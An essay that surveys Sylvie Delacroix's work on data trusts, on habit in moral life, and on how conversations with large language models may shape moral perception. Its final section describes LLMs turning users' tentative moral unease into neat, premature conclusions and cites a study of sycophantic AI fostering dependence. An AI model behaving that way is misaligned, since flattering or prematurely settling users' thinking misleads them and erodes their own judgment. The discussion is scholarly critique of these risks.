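# Sylvie Delacroix on data trusts, habit and large language models in moral life

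## Data trusts: pooling legal rights over personal data, from 2019

Sylvie Delacroix is a legal philosopher who writes about ethics, data and artificial intelligence. She taught at University College London and the University of Birmingham before moving to King's College London, where she holds the Jeff Price Chair in Digital Law and directs the Centre for Data Futures. Her staff profile, *Professor Sylvie Delacroix*, describes her research as a search for whatever can weaken people's capacity to question the way things are. She applied this concern to habit in a 2022 book. In 2019, she and Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had applied it to personal data and proposed a new kind of legal institution, the data trust.

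### Data rights and legal trusts

Anyone who uses a phone, a loyalty card or a hospital leaves records with organisations that decide what to do with them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain kept in its own version after Brexit, calls these organisations data controllers. It gives a person the right to ask for a copy of the data a controller holds about her (access), have it deleted (erasure), or move it to another service in a machine-readable format (portability). Each right has limits. Portability covers only data the person provided, knowingly or not, and only where the controller relies on her consent or on a contract with her. A controller can refuse erasure if it has an overriding legitimate interest in keeping the data. Access is broader, but the controller has a month to answer and can reply in a format that makes the data hard to reuse.

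Few people use these rights. In *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), Delacroix and Lawrence cite a study by Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten of how organisations replied to access requests. A substantial share of the organisations did not comply with the law. Some large ones reported that they had never received a request before, although the right was more than fifteen years old.

In a legal trust, one person, the settlor, puts an asset under the control of a trustee, who must manage it for a beneficiary. A grandparent might leave savings in trust for a child. The arrangement goes back to fourteenth-century England, where a special court, the court of equity, helped people whom the common law left without a remedy, including crusaders who had signed over the title to their land before leaving. Delacroix and Lawrence propose putting data rights in trust. The settlors and the beneficiaries would usually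 be the same people. Members would pool their rights, and a trustee would exercise those rights for them under the trust's written terms.

### Why existing remedies fall short

Delacroix and Lawrence start from the data that people "leak" every day as they shop, sleep and talk to friends. Most of these facts are trivial on their own, but over time they add up to a detailed picture of what someone is like and what moves her. Organisations use that picture to make many small decisions about her, such as which adverts or news items she sees. A person can contest a refused mortgage, but nobody goes to court over one advert, even though such small decisions can together change the course of a life. Delacroix and Lawrence worry that a person's recorded past comes to limit who she can become. They borrow the idea of "social cruelty" from the philosopher Andrea Sangiovanni, who uses it for the wrongful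 exploitation of someone's vulnerability in ways that damage her ability to keep an integral sense of self. Their case is philosophical and they do not measure how far profiling narrows anyone's life, so a reader who doubts that it does will find the rest of the proposal less urgent.

Consent, the obvious protection, in practice lets people only accept or refuse. Users of a social network face long terms that the company can change later, and they may feel obliged to accept if their friends or community groups depend on the network. Patients often have to decide about medical research while awaiting a serious diagnosis. Contracts have a similar weakness, because an individual can rarely bargain with a large company. They also don't protect people from data brokers, who trade in information about people they have never dealt with.

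Regulation such as the GDPR exists partly to correct this imbalance. Delacroix and Lawrence consider it necessary but doubt that it can be enough. It applies one approach to people with different attitudes to risk and different moral and political aims, and much of its enforcement happens after the damage is done. For example, the British regulator fined the credit agency Equifax £500,000, the largest fine then available, only after it had lost consumers' data in 2017.

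Delacroix and Lawrence argue that owning personal data, an idea more common in the United States, would give people less control than the word "ownership" implies. They use an analogy from the legal scholar Barbara Evans, in which rights over data resemble those of someone whose land borders a river. Neighbours upstream and downstream have claims too, and the public may need to navigate the river. An owner would also still need the time and knowledge to watch what happens to her data, which most people lack, and money paid afterwards is a poor remedy for harm to a person's sense of self.

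### What goes into the trust

There was already an objection to data trusts. Earlier in 2019, the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, had published a legal report by Chris Reed and two law firms, BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons. It concluded that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires, so no one can build a legal trust on it.

Delacroix and Lawrence reply that the trust would contain rights, so the status of the data itself does not matter. Similarly, when a solicitor keeps a client's money in a client account, what the solicitor holds in trust is a right to payment from the bank. Nor does it matter that data is easy to copy, since the same is true of inventions and songs, and trustees commonly hold intellectual property rights. Their reply is convincing on this point, and it means that the scope of a data trust in any country depends on which data rights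 that country's law grants. A Data Trusts Initiative working paper on international practice later called the existence of such rights a prerequisite.

Delegating data rights is harder. Some rights are too personal for anyone else to hold, and a Canadian court ruled that a licence to practise dentistry is one of them. Delacroix and Lawrence see no public policy reason to treat data rights the same way. But they concede that the GDPR, as it stood in 2019, did not let people mandate someone else to exercise their rights of access, erasure and portability. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit body to complain to a regulator or go to court on her behalf, and in some cases to claim compensation, but it does not mention those three rights, which a data trustee would need most.

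They answer that a national parliament could fill the gap, probably without breaching EU law, because controllers' obligations would stay the same. They add that the contracts and companies favoured in the ODI's report would face the same obstacle, since those also depend on a third party exercising people's rights. This is a fair reply to the report, but it means that every version of the idea needs legislation first.

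The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 goes part of the way towards data trusts. It sets rules for data intermediaries, including services that help individuals exercise their GDPR rights, and requires those services to act in the individuals' best interest. Its preamble also says that these rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. In Britain, a solicitor or other agent can already make an access request with a client's authority. A trustee in the 2019 sense would decide when and how to use the rights of thousands of people at once, rather than only pass on their instructions.

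A data trust may be possible even if members cannot transfer their data rights. A 2021 University of Birmingham announcement, *Birmingham Law School researcher contributes to joint report on data trusts*, defines a data trust as a pool of members' data rights "or the beneficial interest in those rights". English law sometimes allows a trust over a right that its holder cannot transfer; Delacroix and Lawrence cite a case involving the boxing promoter Don King. A member might therefore remain the formal holder of her rights while the trust took the benefit of them. This would presumably mean more paperwork for the member, and sparing people such work was one of the reasons for having a trustee.

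### What the trustee owes

A trustee owes a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act only in the interest of the trust's members. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of care, which a person satisfies by taking reasonable steps to avoid foreseeable harm. A trustee may take a fee, but may not profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with the members'. If members bring a claim, the trustee has to show that she pursued their interests loyally and prudently. Courts can supervise the trust and enforce it. Delacroix and Lawrence emphasize this power of the courts because a contract or a company does not easily reproduce it.

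The demand for loyalty also separates their plan from a better-known American one. Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, had suggested that governments offer companies tax and other incentives to become "information fiduciaries" for their users. He wanted the duties kept fairly narrow, since broad ones might stop online services from making any money from data. Delacroix and Lawrence think this concession reveals a conflict of interest, because a company that must earn as much as it can for shareholders cannot also owe undivided loyalty to the people whose data it sells, any more than a doctor can take commission on the drugs she prescribes. They make the same objection to Lilian Edwards's 2004 proposal that the law treat data collectors as trustees. Delacroix and Lawrence need a trustee who is independent of the companies because they do not accept the large platforms' business model, which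 Balkin accepts and tries to reform.

### Many trusts, and an example

Delacroix and Lawrence also want many trusts. One might open its members' data to medical researchers, another might seek the best financial return, and a third might minimise exposure. People could switch as their views changed, and society could compare different ways of sharing data in practice. The law would still set limits. Parliament could, for example, require every trust to share certain health data. For trusts to compete, new ones must be easy to set up, data must be secure, and people must be able to move or erase their data much faster than they can now. Delacroix and Lawrence imagine automated access in milliseconds instead of a month, as now.

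Suppose, as a simplified example, that 40,000 of a fitness app's 400,000 users join a trust whose terms allow medical research but forbid advertising that draws on health data. The trustee makes access requests for all of them, compares the replies, and finds that the company passes sleep records to advertisers. A single user would probably have missed the pattern, and the company would hardly have noticed her leaving. The trustee can now bargain with the company, which stands to lose a tenth of its users. The members will stay if the company stops the practice. Otherwise, the trustee will use their portability rights to move their histories to a rival app and ask the company to erase what remains.

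Because of gaps in the law, the company does not have to provide a portable copy of the health scores it has calculated from members' sleep data, and it may contest the erasure. It might also refuse to deal with the trustee at all, arguing that members cannot delegate these rights.

The trustee's leverage in the example comes entirely from the number of members, so it depends on enough people joining. Delacroix and Lawrence expect interest to be low, because the risks are unfamiliar and companies collect much of the data without people noticing. They fear that trusts might strengthen only those who already understand the problem. One remedy would be to make large data controllers tell users about the available trusts. Another would be to enrol people by default in a publicly funded trust, as happens with some pensions, with an easy way out and regular reminders of the alternatives. They are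 rightly wary of the paternalism in this. Much of the case for data trusts rests on members choosing terms that fit their own values, which people enrolled by default have not done.

The 2019 paper leaves open who would pay the trustee. A strict duty means little if the trustee cannot compensate members for careless management, so trustees may need liability insurance. Delacroix and Lawrence ask whether the state might fund this insurance, as it does for many doctors. Members could pay a subscription instead, but that would exclude people unwilling or unable to pay. Charging researchers and companies for access to data would spread the cost, but it would give the trustee a reason to share more than members would like.

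### From paper to pilots

Institutions took up the idea quickly. In October 2020 the University of Cambridge announced the Data Trusts Initiative, a programme of research and pilot projects co-chaired by Lawrence and Delacroix and funded by the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy. In March 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Council, which advised the British government, published a joint report, *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship*. It examined data trusts alongside data cooperatives and arrangements that use company law or contracts. The University of Birmingham explained at the time that a trust differs from a cooperative in its built-in safeguards, which are the trustee's fiduciary duty and the court's power to intervene.

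By then the term "data trust" had several meanings. A 2017 review of the British AI industry by Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti had used it for a repeatable framework that helps organisations share data. The Open Data Institute's *Data trusts could be a useful way of increasing access to data* defines it as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which could be a company or a contract. Delacroix and Lawrence accept that data-sharing frameworks are useful, but doubt that they have much in common with legal trusts. People can act on the wider definition under existing law, but it also lets a body call itself a data trust without owing the people behind the data any special loyalty. The two sides still worked together. The institute helped to produce the survey of data trusts in *Enabling data sharing for social benefit through data trusts*, a report for the Global Partnership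 on AI from a project that Lawrence co-led.

The Initiative sought pilots with independent trustees, collective negotiation over the use of data, and strong accountability, according to the call advertised in C2D3's *Data Trusts Initiative*. This was close to the 2019 model. Three British projects received support, but on the public record, none has become a working legal trust that holds its members' data rights.

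Gardner (2022) announced two of them in March 2022. In Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick set out to help residents decide together how to use local data, for purposes ranging from health to the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) describes a year-long pilot "to establish a community data trust". The resulting body is legally a community interest company, a type of company with a social purpose, rather than a trust, and dates from July 2022, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for PROSPECT BRIXHAM CIC (14250019)*. It still exists, and is a partner in University of Plymouth's *Stories of Us*, a 2026 project on how communities can use data and stories to influence local decisions.

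The Born in Scotland Data Trust project concerned a study that follows babies from before birth. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led the project with colleagues at the University of Edinburgh and the Association for Young People's Health. They wanted to give participants, including young people as they grow up, a voice in how researchers use their records. The University of Warwick's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* describes the work as exploring how to put data trusts into practice, and does not report that a trust was set up.

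The fullest evidence comes from the General Practice Data Trust at the University of Manchester, which grew out of a failed government scheme. In May 2021 the National Health Service (NHS) announced that it would collect pseudonymised records from family doctors in England for research and planning unless patients opted out. More than a million did so within a month, and the NHS paused the plan. The episode supports Delacroix and Lawrence's claim that people have power over data when they act in large numbers. However, patients had nobody to negotiate better terms for them, so they could only refuse.

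Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2025) report in *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* that the Manchester study aimed to find out why people had opted out and what might change their minds, not to set up a working trust. The researchers surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants in all. Most participants liked the idea of sharing data for research that helps the NHS, and many strongly disliked private companies profiting from it. They generally favoured a data trust, especially one with patients on its board, although some feared "a compliant board of trustees" or yet another silo. The samples were small, and the focus group members, who were recruited through a patients' association newsletter, knew more about healthcare than most people, so the findings are weak evidence of how many patients would join.

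Redhead and colleagues recommend a charitable incorporated organisation, a legal form that exists only for charities. It can sign contracts in its own name, and its members can elect and remove trustees. Redhead and colleagues reject an ordinary company because its directors owe their duties to the company, which is also relevant to Brixham. Their charity would differ from the 2019 model too, because its trustees would have to pursue a charitable purpose for the public's benefit, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence's trustee answers to the members who pooled their rights. A duty to the public may be an improvement for patients who want to give something back to the NHS.

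In a second phase, funded by the Data Empowerment Fund, the Manchester team built a portal that let people control how their health data was used in research, and tested it in two more focus groups. The University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects* reports broad support for such a system. The largest obstacle was health data literacy, because people would need a good deal of education before they could use the portal's controls. Delacroix and Lawrence had hoped that a trustee would spare members most of these day-to-day choices, but a portal leaves many of them to the members.

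Delacroix's more recent work turns to the people and institutions that such projects lack. The 2019 paper had called for competent data trustees, a profession that did not exist. In October 2025 her centre at King's launched a Data Empowerment Clinic, again with McGovern Foundation money, to support grassroots data projects and train students by involving them in the work. King's College London describes the clinic as a response to a "missing profession". In July 2026 the centre held a workshop on "community data utilities", which it presents as a new institutional model for the AI age, as part of its wider work on community control over AI tools. The centre invited participants to help shape such a utility, so the design was still open.

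## Habitual Ethics? (2022): when habits serve moral life and when they harden

Phones, trackers and recommendation systems record people's habits and can shape them with unusual precision. In *Habitual Ethics?*, Delacroix (2022) asks what would happen if people became unable to change the habits they form in this way. At the end of the book, she returns to data trusts as one remedy for this larger problem.

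Delacroix argues that people seldom act on pure deliberation, and that when they do deliberate, they depend on habits of thought and attention they formed long before. If those habits harden, she argues, deliberation suffers as well. Much of the book argues against the view that habits are rigid by definition and that acting ethically means stepping back from them to deliberate. On that view, a few more habits will do no harm as long as people can still think clearly about which technologies to build and use.

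### What counts as a habit

A habit comes from repetition, and it exists only once the person has stopped noticing the repeated pattern, at least for a moment. Delacroix gives the example of a runner who has forced herself out at seven every morning for weeks. One day she finds herself on the pavement in her running clothes, five minutes before a video call that she had been preparing for the night before. The habit she has now formed spares her the effort of getting out of the door, but it has also made her forget the call.

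A habit can begin only if it escapes awareness, but it can survive later scrutiny. Someone who always shakes hands may stop to consider whether to do so in a pandemic and still have the habit. Many neuroscientists use a narrower definition, under which an animal has a habit if it keeps up a behaviour after the reward has lost its value. Delacroix grants that this definition is convenient in the laboratory but thinks it fits people badly, since tying one's shoelaces is a habit that still serves its purpose.

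Delacroix defines habit broadly, to include everything from unconscious tics to piano playing and shared social practices. A definition this broad makes it almost inevitable that moral life depends on habit. The more important question is what separates a habit that can still change from one that cannot.

Her answer is that the person must be able to bring the habit back to awareness and adapt it. A pianist who no longer has to think about her fingers can attend to the music, but she loses this advantage if she can no longer return to a passage and rework it. She also needs to adapt when her musical aims change. In ethics, people may also have to revise their picture of themselves, for instance when they discover that they have unintentionally hurt someone. Delacroix thinks this is harder than improving at chess or tennis, because people defend themselves against that kind of self-doubt.

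Delacroix draws on research into expert intuition, including a study of nurses in neonatal intensive care who could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people can develop reliable intuitions where events are regular and feedback is good. She accepts this but points out that people with the same exposure to an environment can learn very different amounts from it, so the learner's attitude matters too. Feedback is also scarcer in ethics than on a hospital ward; for example, a client who felt dismissed may simply not come back.

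### Why moral change can begin before reasons

Doctors now talk more often with patients about the care they want at the end of their lives, and a hospital may formally require it. Delacroix traces this change to growing unease, among doctors and the public, about relentless medical intervention. She doubts that it began when someone discovered a mistake or found that the conversations produced better results. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Bernard Williams, she compares values to a habitat that people live in without having consciously built it. The habitat can start to feel cramped before anyone can explain why. The example shows how moral change could begin with such unease, but it is not a history of this particular change.

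People therefore need to notice things they cannot yet argue for. Delacroix takes the idea of a "work of attention" from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who thought that most of the business of choosing is over by the time we consciously choose, because what we have been attending to has already shaped what we value. In one of Delacroix's scenes, a commuter who was once troubled by police stop-and-searches has become skilled at walking around the crowds they cause. The same commuter, whose principles are sound, willingly pays a tax to help the homeless but steps past a homeless person's feet. To turn vague unease into arguments, Delacroix recommends small "in-between" forums, such as the cross-disciplinary discussions that already exist in medicine.

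She also argues that reasoning can protect people from what they would otherwise notice. After the Second World War, many philosophers looked for firm rational principles that could withstand a corrupt society. Yet Adolf Eichmann cited Kant's categorical imperative to explain why he made no exceptions for Jews with influential sponsors. Delacroix also uses letters and diaries of lower-level perpetrators, which the philosophers Herlinde Pauer-Studer and David Velleman had analysed. One came from a pharmacist called Kretschmer, whose unit took part in mass executions. The sight of the dead made him gloomy, but he told himself that this was weakness, because Germany was fighting for its survival.

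Delacroix concedes that a few diaries cannot support a general conclusion. Kretschmer's letter also complicates her case. He wrote that the best way to overcome the weakness was to look at dead people more often: "Then it becomes a habit." He believed his ideology permitted what he was doing, but he counted on repetition to numb him to it.

### Teleological plasticity

The philosopher Julia Annas compares virtue with skill and argues that the aspiration to do better keeps a skilled habit from sinking into routine. In *Habitual Sophia?*, Delacroix (2018) agrees that aspiration matters but argues that professionals also need what she calls teleological plasticity (from *telos*, Greek for an aim or end). A tennis player must adapt to the weather and the type of play, but the aim of the game stays the same. A doctor or lawyer must also stay willing to question the aims of her practice, because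 each encounter with a patient or client can change what those aims should be. "Sophia" in the title refers to Socrates' wisdom in recognizing how much he did not know.

Suppose an oncologist is very good at extending her patients' lives, and one patient mainly wants to be well enough to attend his daughter's wedding. If she aspires only to do her job better, she will look for a more effective drug, whereas a doctor with teleological plasticity will first ask whether a longer life is the right aim for this patient, and may decide that it is.

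Delacroix asks this of doctors and lawyers in particular because the people they serve can be vulnerable in a way that a climber who trusts a mountain guide with her life is not. In *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, Delacroix (2018) argues that a grave diagnosis or a murder charge threatens a person's say in who she is, since other people may now see only a patient or a murderer. A professional who treats her as a routine case can make this worse. Delacroix therefore rejects the view of Richard and Daniel Susskind, who write about the future of the professions, that people primarily need a reliable outcome from professionals.

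The trial of Ted Kaczynski, the American mathematician who killed and maimed people with mail bombs, shows how hard the idea is to apply. His lawyers wanted to save him from the death penalty by arguing that he was mentally ill. He objected strongly, because this would discredit the manifesto he considered his life's work. The judge refused to let him represent himself, and he pleaded guilty rather than use that defence. He later described his lawyers as "essentially conventional people" who believed their professional principles left them no alternative. Delacroix, who uses the case to question society's deference to psychiatric expertise, allows that the lawyers may have agonised over his wishes. If so, they questioned their aim and kept it, but to an observer they would have looked the same as lawyers who had never questioned it.

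### A test with virtual patients

Delacroix helped design an experiment on professional habit. In *A Study of Professional Awareness Using Immersive Virtual Reality* (2018), Pan, Collingwoode-Williams and colleagues recruited 64 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) and trainees, and analysed the results of 63. Each sat at a real desk in a virtual consulting room and spoke with Chris, a patient who had received conflicting advice from two heart specialists. Chris had brought his six-year-old son, Tom. He snapped at the boy, ignored his request to go to the toilet, then left the room to take a phone call. Tom visibly relaxed, and the doctor had a minute alone with him.

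The researchers made Chris either openly or more subtly aggressive towards Tom, who behaved identically in both versions. They also made the specialists' letters either long and difficult or short and clear, to change how much the doctor had to think about. Afterwards each doctor wrote up the consultation, and ten raters with experience in child protection used the notes to score, from 0 to 100, how well the doctor had recognised and addressed the risk to Tom.

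The team expected experienced doctors to do better, especially when the signs were subtle, but years of experience made no detectable difference (the correlation with the score was −0.05). Notes averaged 54.2 when Chris was openly aggressive and 27.6 when he was not. They averaged lower with the difficult letters, 37.3 against 45.0, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Doctors who reported more stress or scored higher on neuroticism wrote worse notes, and extraverted and agreeable doctors wrote better ones. Pan and colleagues say the effect of Chris's behaviour supports their hypothesis that experienced doctors would be better at spotting subtle signs, but the difference between the two versions does not show this.

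In the book, Delacroix suggests that the stress and personality results fit her view that changing a habit takes emotional effort. Here the habit would be concentrating on the medical problem. But the study did not measure habits, and these correlations were incidental findings. Pan and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that doctors with better interpersonal skills found Chris less demanding and had more attention left for Tom.

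The study found no effect of experience, which is compatible with Delacroix's claim that practice can dull perception as well as sharpen it, and the researchers mention desensitisation as a possible cause. But they also note that less experienced doctors had received recent, systematic training in child protection, which could have hidden a benefit of experience. They had planned the sample size to detect large effects, so they could have missed a modest one. The study gives some reason to doubt that experience alone makes doctors more perceptive, but hardly any evidence that hardened habits explain the result.

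Chris's influence on the scores may be more relevant to her argument. Doctors are commonly trained to look for signs of abuse in the child, since adults may behave differently in front of professionals. Tom's behaviour stayed the same, but the scores roughly doubled when his father was more aggressive. One would expect this if doctors habitually concentrate on the patient, although an openly aggressive father is also stronger evidence of danger.

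Drewett, Hann and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of the Use of Virtual Reality for Training Healthcare Practitioners*, report a panel discussion on whether the scenario could be used to teach GPs about child protection. Delacroix had already tried virtual reality in a pilot law and ethics class at University College London in 2016–17. Students gave their answer to the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several others from a runaway trolley, and then faced a version of it in virtual reality. According to Delacroix, most acted in a way that contradicted their answer. This shows a gap between what people say and what they do under pressure, but not which of the two was wiser.

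### Law, algorithms and "sheep-like" people

The second half of the book turns from individuals to systems. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart described how law could develop out of custom. A small, close-knit community can live by unwritten rules, but it has no authoritative way to decide which rules count, change them or settle disputes. A legal system gives these tasks to officials. Only the officials need to accept the rules as standards, and everyone else can simply obey. Hart warned that such a society might be "sheeplike", and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse.

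Delacroix thinks Hart could not explain how this happens, because he separated habits too sharply from the practices that produce rules. In her account, when an institution adapts the rules on everyone's behalf, people can fall into rigid, unreflective habits of compliance. They stop developing the new practices from which better laws could grow, and unscrupulous leaders can exploit their obedience.

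Delacroix sees a similar danger in algorithmic systems that personalise what people see and do online. In an ordinary environment, people and their surroundings change each other, and people learn from failed experiments. A system that keeps adjusting itself to a person's recorded profile leaves less room for this. People can read a law and campaign against it, but few ever see the profile that a company has made of them. She therefore asks whether the algorithmic danger is both less visible and more potent than the legal one.

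Her warning of a "mass disability", in which people can no longer change deeply rooted habits, is also phrased as a question. To answer it, researchers would need to follow people for years to see whether their habits become harder to change. The mass opt-out from the NHS data scheme is some evidence against the bleakest version of her warning, although opting out once is easier than changing a habit.

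Delacroix proposes data trusts and "ensemble contestability" as remedies for the passivity that she thinks current systems encourage. Ensemble contestability is a set of design features that let users continually challenge the systems that personalise things for them. Her analysis of law suggests a difficulty for data trusts, because a trustee who decides for thousands of members resembles one of Hart's officials, and the members could become passive in the same way. The plan for many competing trusts reduces this risk only if members compare them and switch.

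### De Caro's objections and the search for a test

The journal *Jurisprudence* published a symposium on the book. Mario De Caro, in *Comment on Sylvie Delacroix Habitual Ethics?*, agrees that philosophers have neglected habit and that most of moral life is unreflective. But he asks about the nature of the values we use to judge habits, and how we can tell which habits to keep. He imagines Jim, who grew up in a racist environment and has since become a convinced antiracist. Jim meets a wounded woman from another ethnic group, feels repugnance and wants to run away. He makes a rational effort to overcome his reaction and helps her. De Caro argues that deliberation may be infrequent but is crucial in cases like this one.

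In the book, Delacroix never denies that people can deliberately correct a habit, so she can accept what Jim does. She would probably reply by asking how he came to reject racism, and whether meeting people influenced him more than argument did. On the nature of values, she rules out any standpoint beyond human practices. She relies instead on what the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi calls immanent criticism, which judges a practice by norms already at work in it, including norms that nobody has put into words. This defence is weak where the surrounding norms are corrupt, as they were in Kretschmer's Germany.

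De Caro's question about which habits to keep is harder for Delacroix. Kretschmer's distress and Jim's repugnance are both immediate reactions, and neither man could tell from the strength of the feeling whether to trust it. Her best answer is "responsiveness to the other", a readiness to engage with people one has not learned to notice. Kretschmer's distress was a response to the people who had been killed, whereas Jim's repugnance drives him away from a wounded woman who needs help. This idea separates the two cases correctly, but only by assuming that the victims and the woman matter morally, which is the sort of value De Caro wanted her to explain.

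The book gives a rough test for whether a habit has hardened, based on whether the person can notice it and whether she changes course when the situation or the proper aim changes. An observer can check part of this by altering the situation, as the virtual-reality study did. But a rigid habit can be worth keeping, such as a judge's habit of refusing every bribe without a second thought. Delacroix herself raises the opposite possibility, that people who came to support mass murder had habits of thought that were too flexible.

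Responsiveness to others could fill this gap, but Delacroix accepts that nobody can respond to everyone all the time. The test is therefore easiest to apply in a profession whose duties already determine who deserves attention. British GPs are responsible for identifying possible child abuse, so a doctor who overlooks Tom has missed something it was her job to notice.

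## What talking with language models may do to moral perception

In the virtual-patient experiment, doctors had to notice that a child might be at risk while they were busy with something else. Delacroix calls the trained ability to do this moral perception. Her recent work asks what may happen to it now that people talk through their worries with large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Her fullest answer is in *Designing with Uncertainty* (Delacroix, 2025), an article in *Minds and Machines*. The article makes a philosophical argument and reports no experiments of her own, and some steps in the argument are better supported than others.

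### From conversation to habit

Delacroix begins by claiming that people experience LLMs as conversational partners. Because the replies are fluent and people are used to making sense of the world by talking, they show the machine the same good faith they show each other. This is mostly an observation, and others have found support for it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, cite surveys in which 30% of teenagers said they talked to an AI instead of real people for "serious conversations", and nearly half of respondents under 30 had used one for relationship advice. LLMs can also sound human on moral subjects. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants who tried to tell an LLM's justifications from a human's did better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

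The second claim is that people refine their moral intuitions in conversation. Delacroix argues for this at length, but relies on other philosophers rather than studies of how people learn.

She then infers that LLMs will shape their users' habits of perception and interpretation, "just like any conversational partner". She largely assumes this likeness instead of arguing for it. A friend can be hurt by what you say, or remember it a year later, and perhaps conversation changes people because of such things. If so, an LLM might have much less influence than a friend who used the same words.

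Delacroix's last claim is that a tendency in the way a model talks could affect whole professions and political debate, because a single model talks with millions of people, whereas a person with rigid moral views influences the people they know. In an online talk, announced in the University of Copenhagen's *Conversational AI and Democratic Renewal*, she described the risk as a standardisation of moral discourse, in which LLMs favour established ways of putting things. Scale would multiply any effect that LLMs have on individual users, but it is not evidence that such an effect exists.

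### Moral thoughts that are not yet arguments

Iris Murdoch's best-known example of moral perception is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law unpolished and tiresomely childish, though she never lets it show. Then she admits to herself that she may be snobbish and jealous, and she looks again. She gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. The mother-in-law behaves just as she did before, but the change in how she sees her daughter-in-law is morally important. Delacroix quotes Murdoch's description of such attention as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality".

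The example is awkward for Delacroix in one respect, because the mother-in-law does all this alone. Delacroix holds that people develop the capacity for attention by talking with others who notice different things. She could reply that the mother-in-law learned to question herself in earlier conversations. This claim about human development is plausible but would need testing.

Delacroix takes from Bernard Williams the idea that moral thought can be more or less articulate, ranging from a vague sense that something is wrong to a position a person could defend at a public meeting. Williams thought that a worthwhile life requires people to "feel more than they can say, and grasp more than they can explain". Delacroix therefore does not regard the vague end as a defect. She thinks people need to move back and forth along the whole range, and that they need places to do it.

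She borrows a term for these places from Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst. Winnicott wrote about the blanket or teddy bear that comforts a small child when its mother is away. The child treats this "transitional object" as partly its own creation and partly a thing in the world, and sensible parents do not make it decide which it is. Delacroix's "transitional conversational space" is a setting between private intuition and public debate where people can try out a moral thought before committing to it. Religious communities, civic associations and trade unions have provided such settings. She lectured on the same theme in April 2025, and Dartmouth's *The Architecture of Moral Attention* describes her as studying conversation as a "moral experimentation window".

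Delacroix says that these spaces are eroding, and much of the paper's urgency depends on this claim, but she gives little evidence for it. She cites the political scientist Robert Putnam on how networks of civic engagement improved the performance of Italian regional governments. This is evidence that such networks are useful, but not that people use them to refine their moral perceptions or that they have stopped doing so.

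### Two ways to flatten moral talk

Delacroix uses the term "premature formalisation" for turning a tentative thought into a definite statement too early. For example, a man might tell an old friend that he feels uneasy about how his family moved his father into a care home. They might talk for an hour before he realises that nobody had asked his father what he wanted to bring. If he told an LLM instead, it could reply in seconds with a neat account of safety and independence, and conclude that guilt is normal after such a decision. He would then have a position without having found out what was bothering him.

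She calls the other danger context collapse. People talk about right and wrong differently with a close friend, with colleagues and in front of an audience, and each setting supports a different kind of moral thought. These differences may fade if the man takes his unease to the same chat window he uses to draft complaints and work reports, and gets replies in much the same tone.

Delacroix says LLMs could do both, but she does not analyse actual conversations to see how often they do. She also acknowledges that large face-to-face meetings make tentative moral talk difficult. An LLM can ask questions too, so premature formalisation probably depends on how a company has trained the model and what the user asks for.

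Delacroix worries more because she thinks social media has already done damage by rewarding certainty and punishing nuance. She cites several studies against a familiar version of this complaint, Eli Pariser's "filter bubble", in which algorithms show people only what they already agree with. Axel Bruns found that people see a good deal of opposing opinion online, and Andrew Guess and colleagues found that online media are often more politically diverse than people's offline surroundings. Christopher Bail and colleagues found that exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, especially conservatives.

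She concludes that the problem is how people encounter disagreement, not whether they do. Bail's result is compatible with this, but her claim that platforms reward certainty has less support. The study she cites by William Brady and colleagues is about how emotion helps moral messages spread, and an emotional post can be full of doubt.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

Delacroix thinks that LLMs could keep tentative thoughts open by expressing doubt in the right way. She argued in an October 2024 talk, announced by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc (2024), that signalling uncertainty can make room for different viewpoints as well as prompt people to check facts. This requires distinguishing between kinds of doubt. *Beyond Quantification* (Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) defines three, and one of its examples can illustrate them all: a doctor whose patient keeps coming back with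 vague, changing complaints that might indicate domestic abuse.

Epistemic uncertainty is doubt that more information or better methods could in principle remove. The doctor does not know whether the patient has an infection, but she could test for it. She also does not know whether the partner is violent, which may be much harder to find out, but that question also has a true answer.

Hermeneutic uncertainty remains because a situation can legitimately be interpreted in more than one way. Distress can cause physical symptoms, so the doctor might see the visits as a medical problem made worse by stress, or as the only way this patient has found to ask for help. Even with complete test results, two good doctors could understand the same visits differently.

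Ethical uncertainty is the part of hermeneutic uncertainty that arises because human values are unfinished and still changing. The doctor may be unsure whether to ask about violence directly, when a disclosure could put the patient in danger, and whether to write her suspicion in the record. Professional standards guide her, but doctors are still revising them, partly in response to cases like this one.

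A confidence score works well for the infection. If a system rates an infection as 70% likely in many patients, researchers can check whether about 70% of them had one. They cannot run this check on "70% likely to be a cry for help" if both interpretations of the visits are legitimate, because there is no single correct answer to compare the score with. Delacroix and colleagues add that a score directs attention to particular variables, whereas interpretive doubt tends to widen attention to things the doctor had not considered. In an interview with Flynn (2026), also titled *Beyond Quantification*, Delacroix warned that systems that can communicate only measurable doubt may lead people to take other kinds less seriously.

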